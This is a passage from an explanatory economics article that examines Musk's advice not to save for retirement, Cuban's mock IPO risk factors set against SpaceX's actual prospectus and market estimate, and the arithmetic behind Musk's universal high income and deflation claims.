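|---|---|---|
| Saves $500 a month | Has gone without $120,000 of spending, and holds about $206,000 that nobody needs | Has about $416,000 at retirement |
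| Saves nothing | Has enjoyed the $120,000 and lost nothing | Has enjoyed $180,000 of extra spending, and has no savings at retirement |

Following Musk's advice not to save risks a much larger loss than ignoring it. If he is wrong, the non-saver is short $416,000 at an age when it is hard to earn it back. The saver's loss if he is right is a somewhat tighter budget for 20 years, after which the saver gets everything anyway.

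If the savings will be worth either the full $416,000 or nothing, saving means giving up $180,000 for a chance at $416,000. On average, saving leaves the worker with more money unless the chance that Musk is right and the savings end up worth nothing is above 57%.

This figure is too low, because a dollar matters more to people who have few of them. Suppose the worker takes home $4,000 a month and can expect a state pension of $1,800. The savings would add about $2,430 a month if drawn down over 25 years at the same 5% return. Saving therefore cuts the worker's spending by an eighth for 30 years and more than doubles it for the next 25. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in spending matters equally to rich and poor. On that assumption, stopping makes sense only if the chance that savings become worthless is above about 81%. In March, Musk put the chance of a "great" future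 at about 80%, perhaps more. The chance that savings become worthless must be lower than that, since a great future may still have rents.

The worker can also stop saving at any time, but starting late is hard. Someone who waited 20 years and found that Musk was wrong would have to save about $2,680 a month for the last ten years to reach the same $416,000.

The 5% return is an assumption, but at 2% the worker would still end up with about $246,000. If an employer matched every dollar, the worker would pay only $250 of the $500 and would lose half as much if Musk were right.

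### What economists and advisers answered

Financial professionals rejected the advice almost at once. In RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026), published on 15 January, the New Zealand economist Shamubeel Eaqub argued that saving needlessly would do less harm than not saving and then needing the money. "If it turns out better than you expected, yay," he said, and if not, "you're still good." He added that creating wealth is different from distributing it, and that no mechanism exists to make everyone equally well off.

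Dean Anderson, who founded the investment firm Kernel Wealth, called relying on future governments or trillionaires "not a plan". He also pointed out that Musk owes his own fortune to owning assets, which is a reason to save. Anderson has an interest in saying so, since his firm earns money from people who invest, but that does not affect whether his argument is sound. Christopher Walsh of the comparison site MoneyHub overstated the case when he said that nobody would provide for your retirement except you, since New Zealand pays a state pension to nearly everyone over 65.

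A financial adviser writing for Fox News gave the conventional advice to keep paying into retirement accounts, take the employer's match, and build an emergency fund. The adviser argued that savers would already own real assets if abundance came.

The economist Allison Schrager replied to Musk in a column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) carried on 27 January, taking the possible futures one at a time. If AI turns out like railways or electricity, growth will stay modest (it averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929), and share prices will probably not rise enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI disappoints, the market may fall and take years to recover, and people will clearly need savings. If AI kills everyone, Musk is right that nobody needs a pension, but she doubts he meant this.

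In Schrager's most interesting case, AI succeeds, and people live longer and need money for more years. Musk agreed on the January podcast that a significant increase in lifespan was likely. If retirement lasted 45 years instead of 25, the $416,000 would provide about $1,940 a month instead of $2,430. Schrager also expects old people to want human carers, whose wages would probably rise because AI could not replace them.

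Musk disagrees about the carers. At Davos he said that robots would look after elderly parents because there are not enough young people to do it. He may well be right about lifting, washing and medication, and that would make old age much cheaper. It is less plausible that robots could provide company, and Schrager finds growing old among them "pretty grim". But even if she is wrong about care, a retired person would still need somewhere to live.

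Many Americans already have little saved. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of adults had put aside enough for three months' expenses, down from 59% in 2021, and fewer than half could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. Those who could not would need a universal high income to start before they faced a bill that large.

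## March to June 2026: Cuban's mock risk disclosure and SpaceX's real one

Cuban had already questioned Musk's optimism three months before he wrote his parody. In late December 2025, the US government estimated that output had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, and Musk responded on X by predicting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. He added that "triple-digit is possible in ~5 years" if growth follows "applied intelligence", as he thought it should. Cuban accepted that AI could speed up growth but asked, according to Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Says We Need To Talk About Robot Taxes* (2025), "How concentrated do you think the wealth generation will be?"

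Triple-digit growth means that output at least doubles every year. Even in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, where machines eventually do every task, growth reaches only 18% a year. Musk also assumes that more intelligence produces more output. Kording and Marinescu doubt this, because a delivery firm with perfect software still has to buy more vans to deliver more. The earliest date for Musk's double-digit forecast is late December 2026, so it is too soon to judge it.

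Suppose he is right, and an economy's income doubles in a year from $100 to $200. If workers received $60 of the original $100, they lose out as a group if their share drops below 30%, since 30% of $200 is $60. After five doublings, the economy's income is $3,200, and workers need only 1.9% of it to keep their $60. Very fast growth would make it cheap to support workers, as Korinek argued, but nothing would oblige the owners of the machines to do so. The workers' $60 might also all go to a few engineers, leaving the van driver with nothing.

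Cuban, who favoured a tax on robots, wanted governments to plan before the growth arrived because he thought it might be impossible to respond afterwards. Marinescu has given a good reason to hurry. She told Rogelberg she worried that people who had done well out of AI would later ask why they should pay for other people's problems. "But right now, we don't yet know exactly who wins, who loses," she said. People agree more readily to insurance while they might still need it themselves.

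On 28 March 2026 Musk wrote on X, "Working will be optional in the future." Cuban replied the same day that he couldn't wait to read "the Risks section of your IPO Prospectus", then wrote a mock version. Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Fires Back At Musk's 'Work Optional' Vision* quotes the opening of his post. Sri (2026) reported in *Will SpaceX IPO Prospectus Be Written By Grok?* that investors expected SpaceX to file any day for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says Work Will Be Optional* says the parody was about an offering by X, but SpaceX already owned X by then.

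### What risk factors are for

American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers who lose money can sue if the prospectus misstated a material fact or left out one they needed to avoid being misled. Companies therefore have good reason to list every danger their lawyers can think of, since shareholders will find it hard to sue over a loss they were warned about.

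A company can list a risk factor without predicting that it will happen. SpaceX's amended prospectus of 3 June has 38 pages of risk factors, from collisions in orbit to lawsuits over gas turbines, mostly without estimates of how likely each one is. A company may also leave out something it thinks could happen because it considers the risk too remote or too minor to affect the share price.

Risk factors exist to protect investors, so a company that expected its products to put a million people out of work would not have to list that as a risk if its shareholders stood to profit. The job losses would become a risk to the company only if they could hurt it in turn, for example by leading to a new tax or leaving its customers poorer. In his joke, Cuban presented consequences that would fall mostly on workers and governments as risks to shareholders, which several of them would be.

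### Cuban's items and SpaceX's

Cuban's imaginary company expected to rebuild all its processes within four years to "optimize the replacement of humans with humanoids and AI". Cuban was exaggerating for effect, so it would be wrong to quote him as predicting that companies will do this by March 2030. Yahoo Finance's *Mark Cuban Says If Work Becomes Optional Like Elon Musk Predicts* nevertheless treats the four years as a serious timeline. Musk himself allows at least five years beyond that date.

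None of SpaceX's risk factors mentions replacing its staff with robots or AI. Instead, SpaceX told investors that skilled engineers are "likely to remain a limited resource in the foreseeable future", and that it depends heavily on Musk and has no life insurance on him. This does not contradict his prediction, because the foreseeable future may be only a few years, and a company can be short of rocket engineers while it sells software that replaces clerks.

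SpaceX wants to sell such software. With Tesla, it is developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to operate computers as people do and to "create a fully AI-operated software company". SpaceX describes this as a business opportunity, as one would expect, since its shareholders would gain if it worked.

SpaceX's disclosure comes closest to Cuban's point in a long passage about errors and misuse. SpaceX says that if people see AI as "significantly disruptive to society", governments may restrict or ban it, and there may be unrest. SpaceX does not specify the disruption, but mass unemployment would surely qualify, and Musk himself had predicted social unrest on the January podcast.

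**Material to train Grok.** Cuban's next mock risk was that the company would need a constant supply of other people's intellectual property to train Grok, and the right to use it. SpaceX went further in its real disclosure, reporting that it was already a defendant in a copyright case over the works used to train its models and that more plaintiffs might follow. In February, the Irish data protection authority had also opened an inquiry into how Grok handles Europeans' personal data.

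SpaceX also warned that Grok could get worse if users left X or their posts declined in quality, because it learns partly from those posts. If Grok's abilities come partly from millions of people's writing, those people have some claim on the money it makes. But a licence fee would go mainly to those who had written or drawn a great deal, and the van driver would probably receive very little.

Cuban then warned that if work became optional, governments at every level would introduce "new and unpredictable taxes", including a "robot utilization tax" and a "token utilization tax". He wrote that these could "completely change the economics of our industry". This is the strongest argument in the post. GOBankingRates points out that individual income taxes supply about half of US federal revenue, and Social Security and Medicare taxes another 35%.

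The couple described earlier earn $80,000 a year between them. They and their employers pay 15.3% of this, or $12,240, in Social Security and Medicare taxes, and the couple also pay income tax. If machines took both jobs, the government would lose that money just as the family began to need help. It would still collect some income tax from the machines' owners, on dividends and on gains from selling shares, but it would almost certainly look for new revenue.

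Shareholders would have reason to care about a token tax. SpaceX tells them that AI companies compete largely on the cost of each token, and that it expects to become cheaper than its rivals. If SpaceX could process a million tokens for $1 and a rival for $2, SpaceX would be 50% cheaper. If a government then taxed both at $2 per million, their costs would rise to $3 and $4, and SpaceX would be only 25% cheaper.

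SpaceX's risk factors don't mention robot taxes. They contain only a general warning that changes in tax law could expose the company to "new or additional tax liabilities", which would cover almost any tax, including a robot tax.

**Nasdaq and the Grok blockchain.** Cuban's imaginary company warned that Nasdaq, its chosen stock exchange, "may not be able to implement AI effectively", which could leave investors unable to trade its shares. As a backup, it would move the shares to a new blockchain created by Grok. A blockchain is a shared digital ledger, and shares recorded on one are called tokens, unrelated to the tokens of text that AI models process.

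SpaceX did choose Nasdaq, but it warned investors only that the share price might swing widely, not that the exchange might fail. The closest it comes to a blockchain is a payment service planned for X, which it says could become subject to cryptocurrency rules depending on how it develops. Benzinga argues that people already take such risks seriously because the venture capitalist Tim Draper imagines companies raising money and paying staff through Bitcoin, but this shows only that Draper likes Bitcoin. These two items are jokes with little bearing on whether work will be optional.

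Cuban's mock disclosure ended with a notice that human and machine had written the prospectus together, with "87 percent of the words presented in the prospectus generated by Grok". Benzinga reports that Grok wrote 87 percent of Cuban's own post, but the notice reads more naturally as part of the parody. SpaceX's real prospectus ran to about 200,000 words, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI*, and its risk factors include nothing about AI authorship.

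It would not matter much to investors if they did, because a company is responsible for false statements in its prospectus even if a chatbot wrote them. Cuban nevertheless concluded that "contractual protections are going to be insane" and that "our legal system is yesterday".

SpaceX did reduce its investors' legal protections, though by ordinary means. Its bylaws send shareholders' disputes to a business court in Texas, or to arbitration if another court refuses to transfer a case there. They also forbid class actions, in which many small investors sue together. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf only if they hold at least 3% of its shares, alone or as a group. SpaceX valued a 3% stake at about $53 billion, and conceded that in some smaller cases the extra cost of suing could exceed what the shareholder might recover.

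### A market of $28.5 trillion

SpaceX does not list the replacement of workers among its risks, but its estimate of how much it could sell is hard to explain without assuming that workers will be replaced. Wang and Seetharaman reported the estimate for Reuters on 23 April, based on a copy of the filing, which SpaceX made public on 20 May. The company put its "total addressable market", the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion. It called this the largest such market "in human history".

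| Part of the market | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| Starlink broadband | $870 billion | 3% |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $760 billion | 3% |
| Starlink mobile service | $740 billion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% |
| Space | $370 billion | 1% |

Rockets and satellites, which SpaceX is famous for, make up about 7% of the total. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) says the company is marketing itself to investors as an AI business. Yet in 2025 its AI segment, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The $26.5 trillion AI market that SpaceX claims is more than 8,000 times that revenue.

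Much of SpaceX's new AI income comes from renting out computers. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, though after the first three months either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. A full year of payments would be $15 billion, nearly five times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. But this income is from infrastructure, and SpaceX would have to earn the $22.7 trillion by selling applications to businesses.

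SpaceX sets out its assumptions in the prospectus's section on its market opportunity and outlines its method in the risk factors. For AI, it started partly from outside projections of how much computing the world's data centres will need, including one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It then added its own assumptions about how much of that computing would be for AI, how fully the machines would be used, and what customers would pay.

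Any estimate of this kind depends heavily on the assumed price. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. At that rate, customers would have to buy four times as much each year just to keep the market the same size. They may well do so, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper, but a small error in the rate of price decline or usage growth would change the total by trillions of dollars. SpaceX cautions investors "not to give undue weight" to its market data.

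Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* notes that the $28.5 trillion market SpaceX claimed is slightly less than the annual output of the United States and about a quarter of the world's. Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, called the figure "farcical". Uber claimed a market of $5.7 trillion when it went public in 2019. A Reuters columnist said that market would include nearly every journey in 175 countries.

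Companies can also underestimate their markets. In its 1997 prospectus, Amazon mentioned only the $90 billion book trade. The estimate's size alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss it. It is better to ask where customers would get the money.

### Where businesses would find $22.7 trillion

SpaceX leaves China and Russia out of its estimate. The rest of the world produces roughly $90 trillion a year, so businesses would be spending the equivalent of about a quarter of that on AI applications. They spend far less on software now. They could pay for the increase by cutting other costs, of which wages are usually the largest, or by producing more.

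If workers receive a little over half of that output, their pay comes to about $48 trillion. The estimate for business applications is $22.7 trillion, nearly half as much. One possibility is that all of this money comes from savings on wages. A firm might replace the bookkeeper in the couple described earlier, who earns $40,000 a year, with software that costs $10,000 a year. The AI company would then earn a quarter of the bookkeeper's pay. At that rate, AI companies would have to replace workers who earn $91 trillion, almost twice what all workers are paid, to sell that much software.

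If AI did every existing job at a quarter of the current cost, its sales would still fall short of the market SpaceX describes. To reach that size, the software would have to replace every worker and cost about 47% of their wages. That price is hard to reconcile with the abundance Musk predicts, which requires machines to be very cheap. If they are cheap, AI companies can earn such sums only if businesses use the machines to produce far more than people produce today.

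The money could come from economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy of $90 trillion would take nearly eight years to add $22.7 trillion, and at the 18% in Korinek and Suh's scenario it would take less than 18 months. In principle nobody would have to lose a job, but every extra dollar would then go to the AI companies and their suppliers. It is more plausible that some businesses would cut staff while others expanded. SpaceX's estimate therefore does not strictly depend on replacing workers, but it is hard to see how the market could get near that size without replacing a great many of them.

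It does depend on customers who can pay. When the firm replaces its bookkeeper, its owners have $30,000 of the $40,000 and the AI company has $10,000. If they spend this money, or invest it in new data centres, total spending in the economy need not fall. This weakens the common objection that robots don't buy anything, so companies that dismiss their workers will have no one left to buy their products.

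But the firm's owners will spend the money on different things. The bookkeeper spent it on groceries and rent, and the owners already have enough groceries. A supermarket in a town where many bookkeepers had lost their jobs would lose customers and soon stop paying for AI, while a company that built data centres or yachts would do well. Total spending would also fall if the owners left the money idle and nobody else borrowed it to invest.

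SpaceX warns that "reduced consumer spending" could hurt demand for its AI, but it lists this with inflation and high interest rates, as part of an ordinary downturn. It doesn't consider that its own products might reduce that spending. A universal high income would help by giving consumers money to spend. SpaceX's shareholders and the dismissed bookkeeper might therefore both favor one, though the shareholders would presumably prefer that others fund it.

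### The listing, and a fortune above $1 trillion

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June 2026 and opened at $150. The company had planned to raise $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each. According to Rogelberg, Musk's fortune passed $1.1 trillion that day, making him the first trillionaire. At the opening price, his unrestricted SpaceX shares were worth about $715 billion.

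Rogelberg contrasts this wealth with Musk's forecast that money will stop being relevant. Diamandis had raised the same point with Musk in their March conversation, asking, "So just as you're becoming a multi-trillionaire, money starts to have less value?" Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much."

The charge of inconsistency is not very strong. Musk expects money to lose its importance in the future, but until then he needs it to build rockets and data centres. The charge would be stronger if he had given up an income he expected to need, or urged others to buy assets he thought would soon be worthless.

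SpaceX was asking the public to buy its shares but did not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so shareholders could make money only by selling at a higher price. At $150 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.96 trillion, or 105 times its 2025 revenue, so buyers were paying mostly for profits they hoped it would make many years later.

If money became irrelevant, profits after that date would be worth nothing to an investor. For a company whose payments to shareholders grow steadily, the part of its value that comes from after year *n* is

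((1 + growth) ÷ (1 + required return))ⁿ

If payments grow 4% a year and investors require an 8% return, 47% of the company's value today comes from payments more than 20 years away, and 69% from payments more than 10 years away. SpaceX had not yet paid a dividend, so even more of its value depended on distant payments. An investor who was certain that Musk was right about money should therefore have offered much less than $150.

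This is a larger risk than any in Cuban's parody, yet SpaceX's risk factors don't mention it. The omission is defensible, because Musk calls the end of money a guess and a lawyer could reasonably consider it too speculative to be material. Investors might also reply that they would hardly mind losing their savings if everything were free, but they can't count on both the distant profits and the end of money.

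SpaceX's board evidently expects dollars to matter for some time. It granted Musk a billion shares that he will fully own only if the company reaches a series of market value targets and establishes a Mars colony with at least a million inhabitants. He must also remain employed by SpaceX until then.

Musk also told Diamandis that his fortune "just represents some percentage ownership in companies that I built" and was not "sitting in the bank account". This is true, so he is not hoarding cash that he thinks will be worthless. But it makes Cuban's question from December harder to avoid. If machines do nearly all the work, nearly all income goes to whoever owns them, and Musk's fortune consists of large stakes in the kind of companies he expects to build them.

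The listing did little to spread that ownership. It offered 4.2% of the company. If SpaceX had divided those shares equally among 340 million Americans, each would have received about 1.6 shares, worth $245 at the opening price. At that price, the couple described earlier would need to sell 533 shares a year to live on $80,000.

New shareholders also have little say in how the company is run. SpaceX calculated that Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the offering, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can already vote with the billion shares that depend on Mars. Even if the dollar value of his shares stopped mattering, he would still control the company and could decide what its machines made and who received it.

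## April 2026: federal checks for everyone, and the claim of no inflation

Musk had been promising a universal high income since 2023 without saying who would pay it. Shortly after midnight on 17 April 2026, he wrote on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He added that there would be no inflation, because AI and robots would increase output by far more than the money supply grew. He pinned the post to the top of his account, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. Some writers date the post to 16 April, probably because it was still the previous evening further west.

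Musk did not say how large the checks would be, where the money would come from, when payments would start or who would qualify. Particle's *Musk Pushes 'Universal High Income' Government Checks to Offset AI Job Losses* describes payments to people displaced by AI, while eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* describes payments to every citizen. The word "universal" favours eWeek's reading, which would cost trillions of dollars more.

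His other remarks are clearer about the funding, and they suggest that he wants the government to create the money rather than collect it through taxes. QOSHE's *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation* transcribes a video clip that spread on X the same day, in which he said, "We're basically just issuing money to people." In June he wrote that the Treasury should "send money directly to the people", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*. When Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist asked him in July where the revenue would come from, he named no tax. He said the government could print money and prices would still fall, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*.

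### The quantity equation

Economists usually analyse this kind of claim with the quantity equation:

M × V = P × Y

M is the money supply, the cash and bank deposits that people can spend. V is velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar buys newly produced goods and services. P is the average price level, and Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in a year. Each side equals total spending on output, so the equation is true by definition.

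Americans spend roughly $32 trillion a year on output, and the US money supply is roughly $23 trillion (on the measure known as M2, which includes most savings accounts). V is therefore about 1.4. For small changes, the equation becomes

inflation ≈ growth of money + growth of velocity − growth of output

If the money supply grows 5% and output grows 8%, and velocity stays the same, prices fall by about 3%. Musk's conclusion follows in this case. If the money supply grows 20% instead, prices rise by about 12% even with the same growth in output. Prices can also rise when output grows faster than the money supply. If money grows 5% and output grows 8%, as in the first case, a 6% rise in velocity would produce about 3% inflation.

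Musk told Beddoes that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services", and that his conclusion was "just a statement of fact". His definition leaves out the velocity of money, or how often it changes hands. The Mises Institute's *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?* objects that prices also depend on how much money people want to hold.

During the pandemic, the US money supply grew by about a quarter in the year to early 2021, while the government was sending households stimulus checks. Prices hardly moved at first because people held on to much of the money, but annual inflation reached 9% in June 2022. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?* gives the monetarist explanation that too much money was chasing too few goods, though disrupted supply chains and the war in Ukraine also raised prices. Output was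 not growing then as Musk expects it to, so the episode doesn't refute him, but it does show that a year of stable prices after the first checks would not prove him right.

In November 2025, Musk told Nikhil Kamath that output would probably outgrow the money supply within three years, according to Pringle (2025) in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the 'insanely high' national debt*. He conceded in the same conversation that AI "has not yet made enough of an impact on productivity" for that to happen, as transcribed in PolitiQuote's *AI has not yet made enough of an impact on productivity*.

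He has until late 2028, but a year later there was no sign of deflation. In August the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), the agency that measures US output, estimated that consumer prices had risen at an annual rate of 5.3% between April and June, or 3.6% without food and energy. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the following quarter, according to the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth was slower in the previous three quarters, and came to about 2.4% over all four.

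Most people who accept that AI will hold prices down expect a smaller effect than Musk does. Pringle notes that they tend to predict disinflation, in which prices rise more slowly, rather than deflation, in which prices fall.

### New money, taxes and borrowing

Musk's argument matters only for checks that increase the money supply. If the government taxes a shareholder $1,000 and sends it to the van driver from the earlier example, the driver's bank balance rises by as much as the shareholder's falls, so M does not change. Prices might still rise a little, because the driver will probably spend the money sooner than the shareholder would, but preventing serious inflation would not require an enormous increase in output.

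Borrowing from the public has much the same effect. A saver who buys a government bond gives up a bank deposit, and the government pays that money out to someone else. But the money supply grows if a bank or the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys the bond with newly created money.

Musk blurred this distinction when he told Kamath that the United States was increasing its money supply with deficits of about $2 trillion. His figure was about right, since the deficit came to $2.0 trillion between October 2025 and August 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). But how much of a deficit becomes new money depends on who lends to the government.

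If the government creates $1,000 and gives it to the driver, the driver has more to spend and nobody else has less. Prices will rise unless there is more to buy.

### What the checks would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Federal revenue was $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2025). The table shows the yearly cost of paying every adult $12,000, a common proposal for a basic income; $40,000, which would replace the wages of the couple described earlier; or $100,000.

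| Payment per adult | Yearly cost | Share of US output | Compared with federal revenue | Increase in money supply if newly created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.24 trillion | 10% | 62% | 14% |
| $40,000 | $10.8 trillion | 34% | 2.1 times | 47% |
| $100,000 | $27 trillion | 84% | 5.2 times | 117% |

Taxes could conceivably pay for the first of these. Federal revenue would have to rise by 62%, or somewhat less if the payment replaced existing benefits. That figure overstates the burden, because many people would both pay the tax and receive the check. If the couple received $24,000 and paid $20,000 more in tax, other taxpayers would have to cover only the remaining $4,000.

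This probably explains the surprisingly low estimate in Karl Widerquist's *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. Widerquist, a longtime advocate of basic income, puts the cost of a payment just large enough to end official poverty at 2.67% of output, down from over 9% half a century ago. That is about $850 billion a year, or $3,200 per adult. Nobody could live on that, so the estimate must be the cost after subtracting the extra tax that recipients pay. He considers Musk's universal high income "little more than a rebranding" of a generous UBI.

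New money involves no such subtraction. If velocity stayed the same and banks created no money of their own, output would have to grow by the percentage in the last column to keep prices steady in the first year, which is 14% for $12,000 checks. If output grew by 2.4% instead, prices would rise by about 11%.

For $100,000 checks, output would have to grow 117% in a year, more than doubling before the second check arrived. Even Musk has suggested growth that fast only for about 2030.

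In March he gave a lower forecast, that the economy would be at least ten times its current size in ten years. *The Abundance Paradigm* (Brown, 2026) quotes him calling this a "fairly comfortable prediction". Tenfold growth in a decade is about 26% a year. If American output grew that fast from the day the $100,000 payments began, prices would still rise 73% in the first year. After four years they would be about 2.3 times their starting level, and each payment would buy what $44,000 buys today.

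Prices would rise for four years, contrary to Musk's claim. They would then fall, as he predicted, because $27 trillion would be a smaller and smaller addition to a growing money supply. After ten years they would be only 27% higher than at the start.

Creating money also does not increase what there is to buy. As the economist Peter Earle writes in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*, issuing money only "redistributes claims on output". American output is about $118,000 per adult. If each adult consumed $100,000 worth, only $18,000 per adult would remain for new factories, the army, the schools and anything people bought with other income. If output were ten times as large, $100,000 per adult at today's prices would take about 8% of it.

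### The largest check that would not raise prices

The same arithmetic also gives the size of check that Musk's argument can support. If velocity is steady, the money supply can grow as fast as output without raising prices:

payment per adult = growth of output × money supply ÷ number of adults

At last year's growth of 2.4%, this comes to about $2,000 a year. At the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, it would be about $15,000, and at Musk's 26%, about $22,000.

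The couple would receive $44,000 at the highest of these rates, a little over half their old wages. But the money supply would be 26% larger the next year, so the payment could be too. It would pass $40,000 per adult in the fourth year. From then on the government could replace both wages with new money without raising prices, as Musk claims.

These figures are all upper limits. Brown explains that banks create most of the money supply by making loans, because the bank credits the borrower with a new deposit. The government could use the whole amount for its checks only if banks stopped adding to the money supply.

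### Whether prices should fall

Musk also argues that the government would have to send the checks. In a later exchange on X, he wrote that if AI and robots greatly increased output, "you actually MUST issue dollars to people" or there would be "massive disinflation", by which he seems to have meant deflation.

Brown, a lawyer who founded the Public Banking Institute, defends him on this point. She points out that during the Great Depression, food rotted in the fields while people who couldn't afford it went hungry. She wants the Treasury to issue money without borrowing, as Abraham Lincoln's government did with its "greenbacks". Prices in the northern states rose by roughly three-quarters during the Civil War, partly because of the greenbacks.

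Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, would let competition bring prices down. He argued that "merely enforcing existing anti-monopoly laws" would be enough, according to Business Today's *AI impact* (2026). Musk also expects abundance to lower prices, which is one reason he wants to pay people, but Vembu thought Musk was assuming it would not.

Falling prices don't hurt a business whose costs fall as fast. If a robot halves the cost of making a chair, the manufacturer can halve the price and keep the same profit margin. Computers became cheaper for decades while the industry grew. In the Depression, by contrast, firms had to cut prices because their customers had less to spend, and many went bankrupt.

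Deflation hurts debtors whatever causes it. A homeowner who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,500 on a mortgage has $2,500 left. If wages and prices both halve, the payment is still $1,500, and the homeowner has $500 left, which buys what $1,000 did before.

The largest debtor is the federal government, which owes more than $39 trillion. Musk says that AI and robots are the only way to solve its debt problem, but Fortune (2026) pointed out in February that deflation would make the debt larger in real terms. More output might not help, because under the quantity equation, if M and V stay the same, so does total spending in dollars, however much the robots make. The government would be taxing the same number of dollars to repay the same debt. Musk's answer is that interest rates would fall to zero, which would at least stop the debt from growing through interest. Creating money as output grew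 would also help, because dollar incomes could then rise.

So there is a reasonable case for issuing some money in a fast-growing economy. Sending it to everyone would also help people without wages. The falling prices Vembu describes would not help them unless they found other work, though he expects people to keep farming, teaching, nursing and serving as priests. But the amount of new money that would keep prices steady depends on economic growth, so there is no reason to expect it to match what a family needs for rent and groceries.

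### If the jobs go first

The economist Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that Musk's plan "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". Business Today's *Elon Musk's universal high income will bankrupt any nation* (2026) quotes his posts. He accused Musk of assuming a fixed number of jobs and a fixed set of consumer wants. He argued that by that logic there should be no jobs or inflation today, because we already have more than the richest person in 1800 could have imagined.

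This is a good argument against predicting the end of work from past progress, although earlier machines could not do everything that people could. It is less effective against the claim about inflation, which does not depend on people running out of things to want. Output has grown enormously since 1800, but prices have still risen because the money supply grew faster. Musk claims that this time the money supply will not grow faster than output.

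The United States owes dollars and can create them, so "bankrupt" is also the wrong word. If the government paid out far more than it could tax or borrow, it would cause severe inflation before it had to default.

Business Today's *BT Explainer* (2026) gives a more careful version of Sanyal's warning, saying the payments could bankrupt India if it tried them before "super abundance" arrived. It adds that even paying every Indian 7,500 rupees (less than $100) a year would cost nearly ten times the current health budget.

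Timing is a serious problem for Musk's claim because a company can replace workers without producing more. A firm that replaces its bookkeeper with software still has the same set of accounts. Output grows only when the bookkeeper finds other work or the firm uses its savings to expand. The investor Vinod Khosla expects about five years of productivity gains and cost-cutting before a decade of deflation, according to Lichtenberg.

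Suppose 16 million people, about a tenth of American workers, lost their jobs before output had grown at all. Paying each of them $40,000 would cost $640 billion a year, or 2% of output. Even if all of it were new money, prices would rise by only about 3% in the first year. Paying $40,000 to every adult instead would cost 17 times as much and raise prices by 47%.

The government could therefore support displaced workers well before it could afford a universal high income. But it would have to decide who had lost a job to AI. A bookkeeper with a dismissal letter might qualify, while a graduate who had never found a job would get nothing. Universal payments avoid that problem, but the economy would have to produce far more to back them.

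### Houses and land

Pratyush Rai, who runs the software company Merlin AI, objected that if everyone got a large check, everyone would be "competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle", Fox Business reported. On 18 April Musk replied in the wider debate that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", because output would be several orders of magnitude higher, according to Barchart's *Elon Musk says everyone can have a penthouse if they want*. By "penthouse" he presumably meant a large, luxurious flat.

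Realtor.com economists estimate that the United States is short of between 4 and 10 million homes (Briefs, *Musk's "Universal High Income" Pitch Hits A 4 Million-Home Wall*, 2026). The shortage would be a problem if the checks came tomorrow, but robots might solve it, at least where planning rules allowed them to build.

In *What Would Henry George Say?*, Dramé (2026) accepts Musk's reasoning for goods whose supply can expand with demand, but not for land. If a house costs $400,000 and half of that is land, robots that cut building costs by 90% would bring the price down to $220,000. But if people then spent their checks bidding for good locations and the price of land doubled, the house would cost $420,000, more than before the robots.

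Musk could still be right about inflation, because P is an average. Suppose housing makes up a third of consumer spending, roughly its weight in the American consumer price index. If housing doubled in price and everything else fell by half, the average would not change, and official inflation would be zero. The couple, who spend $24,000 on rent and $56,000 on everything else, would need $76,000 to live as before, so they would be slightly better off. A tenant who spent 60% of a small income on rent would need 40% more.

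A universal payment might still leave that tenant better off. Someone who lives on $20,000 a year would need $28,000 after these price changes, and even a $12,000 check would more than cover the extra $8,000. The tenant is most at risk if rents rise early, while the checks are small and robots have not yet made other things cheap.

### When growth slows

Widerquist calls Musk's prediction about inflation possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". His main objection is that a government can't rely on the prediction holding every year. At some point it would probably have to tax wealthier people to reduce their spending and make room for extra spending by those who gained from the payments. Brown concedes that the American colonies tended to print too much paper money, though she expects AI to create the opposite problem.

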